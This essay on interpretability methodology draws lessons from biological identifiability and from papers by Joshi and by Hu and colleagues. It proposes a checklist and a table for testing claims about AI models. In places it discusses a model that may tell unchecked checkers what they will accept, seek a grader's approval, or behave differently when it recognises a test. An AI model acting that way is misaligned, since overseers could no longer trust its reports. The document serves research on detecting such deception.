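Agreement among a model's predictions protects only against uncertainty about its parameters. When Grabowski and colleagues left two of the four proteins out of their model, its predictions fell in a narrow range but were wrong. Allowing for extra feedback loops that did not exist did not cause this problem. If the structure is uncertain, it is therefore safer to start with too many possibilities than too few. AI researchers have more reason to worry about this than biologists, because they have no agreed list of what a network's activations might represent.

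### Must an explanation of an AI system be true?

Some AI researchers think an explanation only needs to be useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who recommend choosing measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal and judging methods by their success on those tasks. On this view, a "deception feature" is adequate if it helps predict and prevent deception, whether or not the model uses it in its computation.

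The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the actual mechanism, because an explanation that works in familiar cases may fail in new ones. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that for safety-critical uses, people have to ask why a method works and when it will fail.

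A claim about honesty is a good test of both views. Suppose a language model has answered honestly in every test, and a company wants it to summarise experiments that nobody else will check. The model may report what it believes, or it may say whatever a person checking the answer would accept. Both explanations predict honest answers when people can check them, but they may predict different summaries in the new job.

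A pragmatist could build a substitute task that is closer to the real goal. For example, researchers might give the model results that appear impossible to check but that they can check secretly. If the model is honest about those results, it is less likely that it just tells checkers what they will accept. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a substitute task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task and fail at the real goal. A careful pragmatist therefore still has to consider possible mechanisms.

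Someone who wants the true mechanism might trace how the model's belief about a result leads to its answer. Such a trace would be strong evidence about situations where the same computation runs. But the new job could activate a different computation that never ran in the tests. The weights contain every such computation, but nobody can yet search a large model for all of them.

To support the claim, the company has to rule out the plausible mechanisms that would make the model dishonest in the new job. If the remaining candidates all make the model report its beliefs, the company doesn't need to know which is right. Evidence from inside the model can suggest mechanisms to rule out and show which situations would activate them, but no method guarantees that the company has considered every plausible mechanism.

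The pragmatists are right that less demanding claims don't need a unique answer. For example, a company that uses a steering vector to make a chatbot more polite, and keeps checking the replies, only needs the vector to work on its customers' messages.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose sorting claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational claims are about what occurs together, interventional claims about the effect of a change, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't by itself support a more demanding kind. Their example of refusal goes through the three kinds in this order.

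The paper applies the same scheme to common research methods. A sparse autoencoder shows that a small number of features can reconstruct the activations. This is an association, and it doesn't rule out other sets of features. Switching off a circuit shows its effect on the tested prompts. Replacing a component's activations can show that the component is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that the model needs it.

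In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They call these mismatches potential, since the figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without implying causation.

They also suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. Knowing the variables up to a linear map is enough to sort inputs into two categories. Steering requires identifying the group of directions for a concept, but not each direction within it. Editing one item of a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual variable. They leave open which of these requirements could be weakened in practice.

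They call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic in one respect. A researcher who has the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token can change one activation and rerun the model with everything else set as before, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The rerun shows what the model would have written if that activation had been different. To find out what the model would have written if it had believed the user was a doctor, the researcher would also need to know which activations make up that belief and which others should change with it.

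Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw finer distinctions from the history of neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They begin with information that is present but unused. Researchers can use signals from many parts of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person is looking at, but only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise it.

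Hu and colleagues also distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but permanent damage to the region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, when researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

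Knowing what each component does is not enough to establish how the components work together. When researchers briefly silenced one half of a brain region in mice preparing to move, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both halves, activity did not recover in time. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one half would not have revealed this arrangement, just as removing only one of two copying units would not reveal its backup.

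Hu and colleagues add that any finding depends on how researchers measured it, and that the choice to study neurons, features or circuits is a hypothesis. They recommend looking for what stays the same when conditions change, such as the subspace shared by sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds.

The two papers agree that decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, and that changing a behaviour doesn't show you've found its only mechanism. But they divide the problem differently. Pearl's hierarchy doesn't separate "this component affects the answer" from "this component compares two names", because both claims need interventions. Hu and colleagues' distinction between effect and role does separate them. Joshi and colleagues specify more exactly which alternatives the evidence leaves open.

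To test whether a model uses some information, Hu and colleagues suggest removing or changing it and checking whether the rest of the computation responds as expected. For the carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama, removing it and changing it gave opposite results, so a researcher who had only changed it could have been misled.

A more general objection is that neither approach has a rule for when to stop. Hu and colleagues' principles form a cycle in which each answer leads to further questions, and researchers can compare only the explanations they have thought of. A pragmatist could fairly ask whether another round would change any decision. *System identifiability in a time-evolving agent-based model*, a study of infections in hospitals, gives the reasonable answer that a failure of identifiability matters in practice only if the remaining possibilities predict significantly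 different values for something people care about.

### A checklist for an AI study

The biologists' routine carries over to AI in five steps:

1. **Name the hypotheses.** List the explanations that could produce the result, including dull ones, and say what each predicts.
2. **Name the observations.** State which prompts, outputs, activations and interventions the study covers.
3. **Look for changes that make no difference.** Find ways to alter the explanation that leave every observation the same, such as rescaling, mixing directions or swapping one hypothesis for another.
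4. **Report what stays the same.** Limit the claim to what all the remaining hypotheses agree on.
5. **Choose the next measurement.** Pick one for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results.

*Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models* lists three ways to deal with an unidentifiable model, and each has a counterpart in AI research. The first is to merge parameters into an identifiable combination, which corresponds to making a weaker claim about an AI system. The second is to measure more variables, and AI researchers can do this by recording next-token scores as well as the final text. The third is to determine a parameter in some other way, and AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to have a known property.

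Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to a model's activations while it answers 500 factual questions. The share of true answers rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and the researcher concludes that v is the model's honesty direction.

The only observation is the share of answers that are true at one steering strength, and at least three hypotheses fit it. The model may have been stating things it believed to be false, and v may make it report its beliefs. Alternatively, v may make it more cautious. If it declined to answer 88 of the 150 questions it used to get wrong, 350 of its 412 remaining answers would be true, which is also 85 per cent. Or v may make it give the answers it expects the grader to accept.

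Several changes leave that observation the same. Doubling the length of v and halving the strength at which the researcher adds it has no effect, because only the product of the two matters. The researcher could also add to v any vector that doesn't affect the score, as in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors. The researcher can safely report that adding v at this strength raises the share of true answers on these questions, since this holds under all the hypotheses, but calling v "the honesty direction" goes further than the evidence.

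Counting declined answers would test the caution hypothesis. To separate the other two, the researcher could train the model on an invented fact, such as that a certain bridge opened in 1931, and check that it gives this date when asked. The researcher would then tell the model in a new prompt that the grader's answer key misprints the date as 1913. The model should answer 1931 if v makes it report its beliefs, and 1913 if v makes it seek the grader's approval.

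Even if the model answered 1931, v might, among other possibilities, make it favour facts from its most recent training. The researcher could test this with a misprinted fact that the model learned earlier. The model might also not use this direction without steering. The researcher could test that by removing the direction from the unsteered model and measuring its honesty, though other parts of the model might compensate. None of these results alone would show that the model stays honest in a setting unlike the tests.

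### Common claims and how to test them

| Claim | Assumption it needs | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely does X in ordinary use | The tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, and the model behaves the same when it recognises a test | Random samples of real conversations; the same tasks with and without signs of a test |
| This layer contains information about X | The probe isn't detecting something that usually accompanies X | New data in which X and its usual companions vary separately |
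| The model uses X | The intervention changes X and doesn't activate an unused pathway | Changing X and removing it; the same method with a variable the model shouldn't have |
| This feature is one of the model's own concepts | The activations have sparse causes that add up, and training recovers them | Retraining with other seeds; a network with random weights; interventions on the feature |
| This circuit is the mechanism | No different circuit explains the behaviour as well | A search for other circuits; switching off pathways separately and together |
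| The model runs this algorithm | The alignment map isn't doing the algorithm's work | New inputs; random networks; deliberately false algorithms |
| This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | Everything the change should not affect stays fixed | A rerun with the same prompt and random numbers and only that change |
| The model has this goal | The observer knows how the model turns goals into actions, and the goal stays the same across settings | Settings in which the candidate goals lead to different actions |
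| The model believes this statement | The method tracks the model's own view, not the text's or the labeller's | Cases where the model knows something that the text and the labeller have wrong |
| The model will stay honest in a new setting | Every plausible explanation of its past honesty also predicts honesty there | Tests that vary whatever makes the new setting different, especially whether anyone can check |
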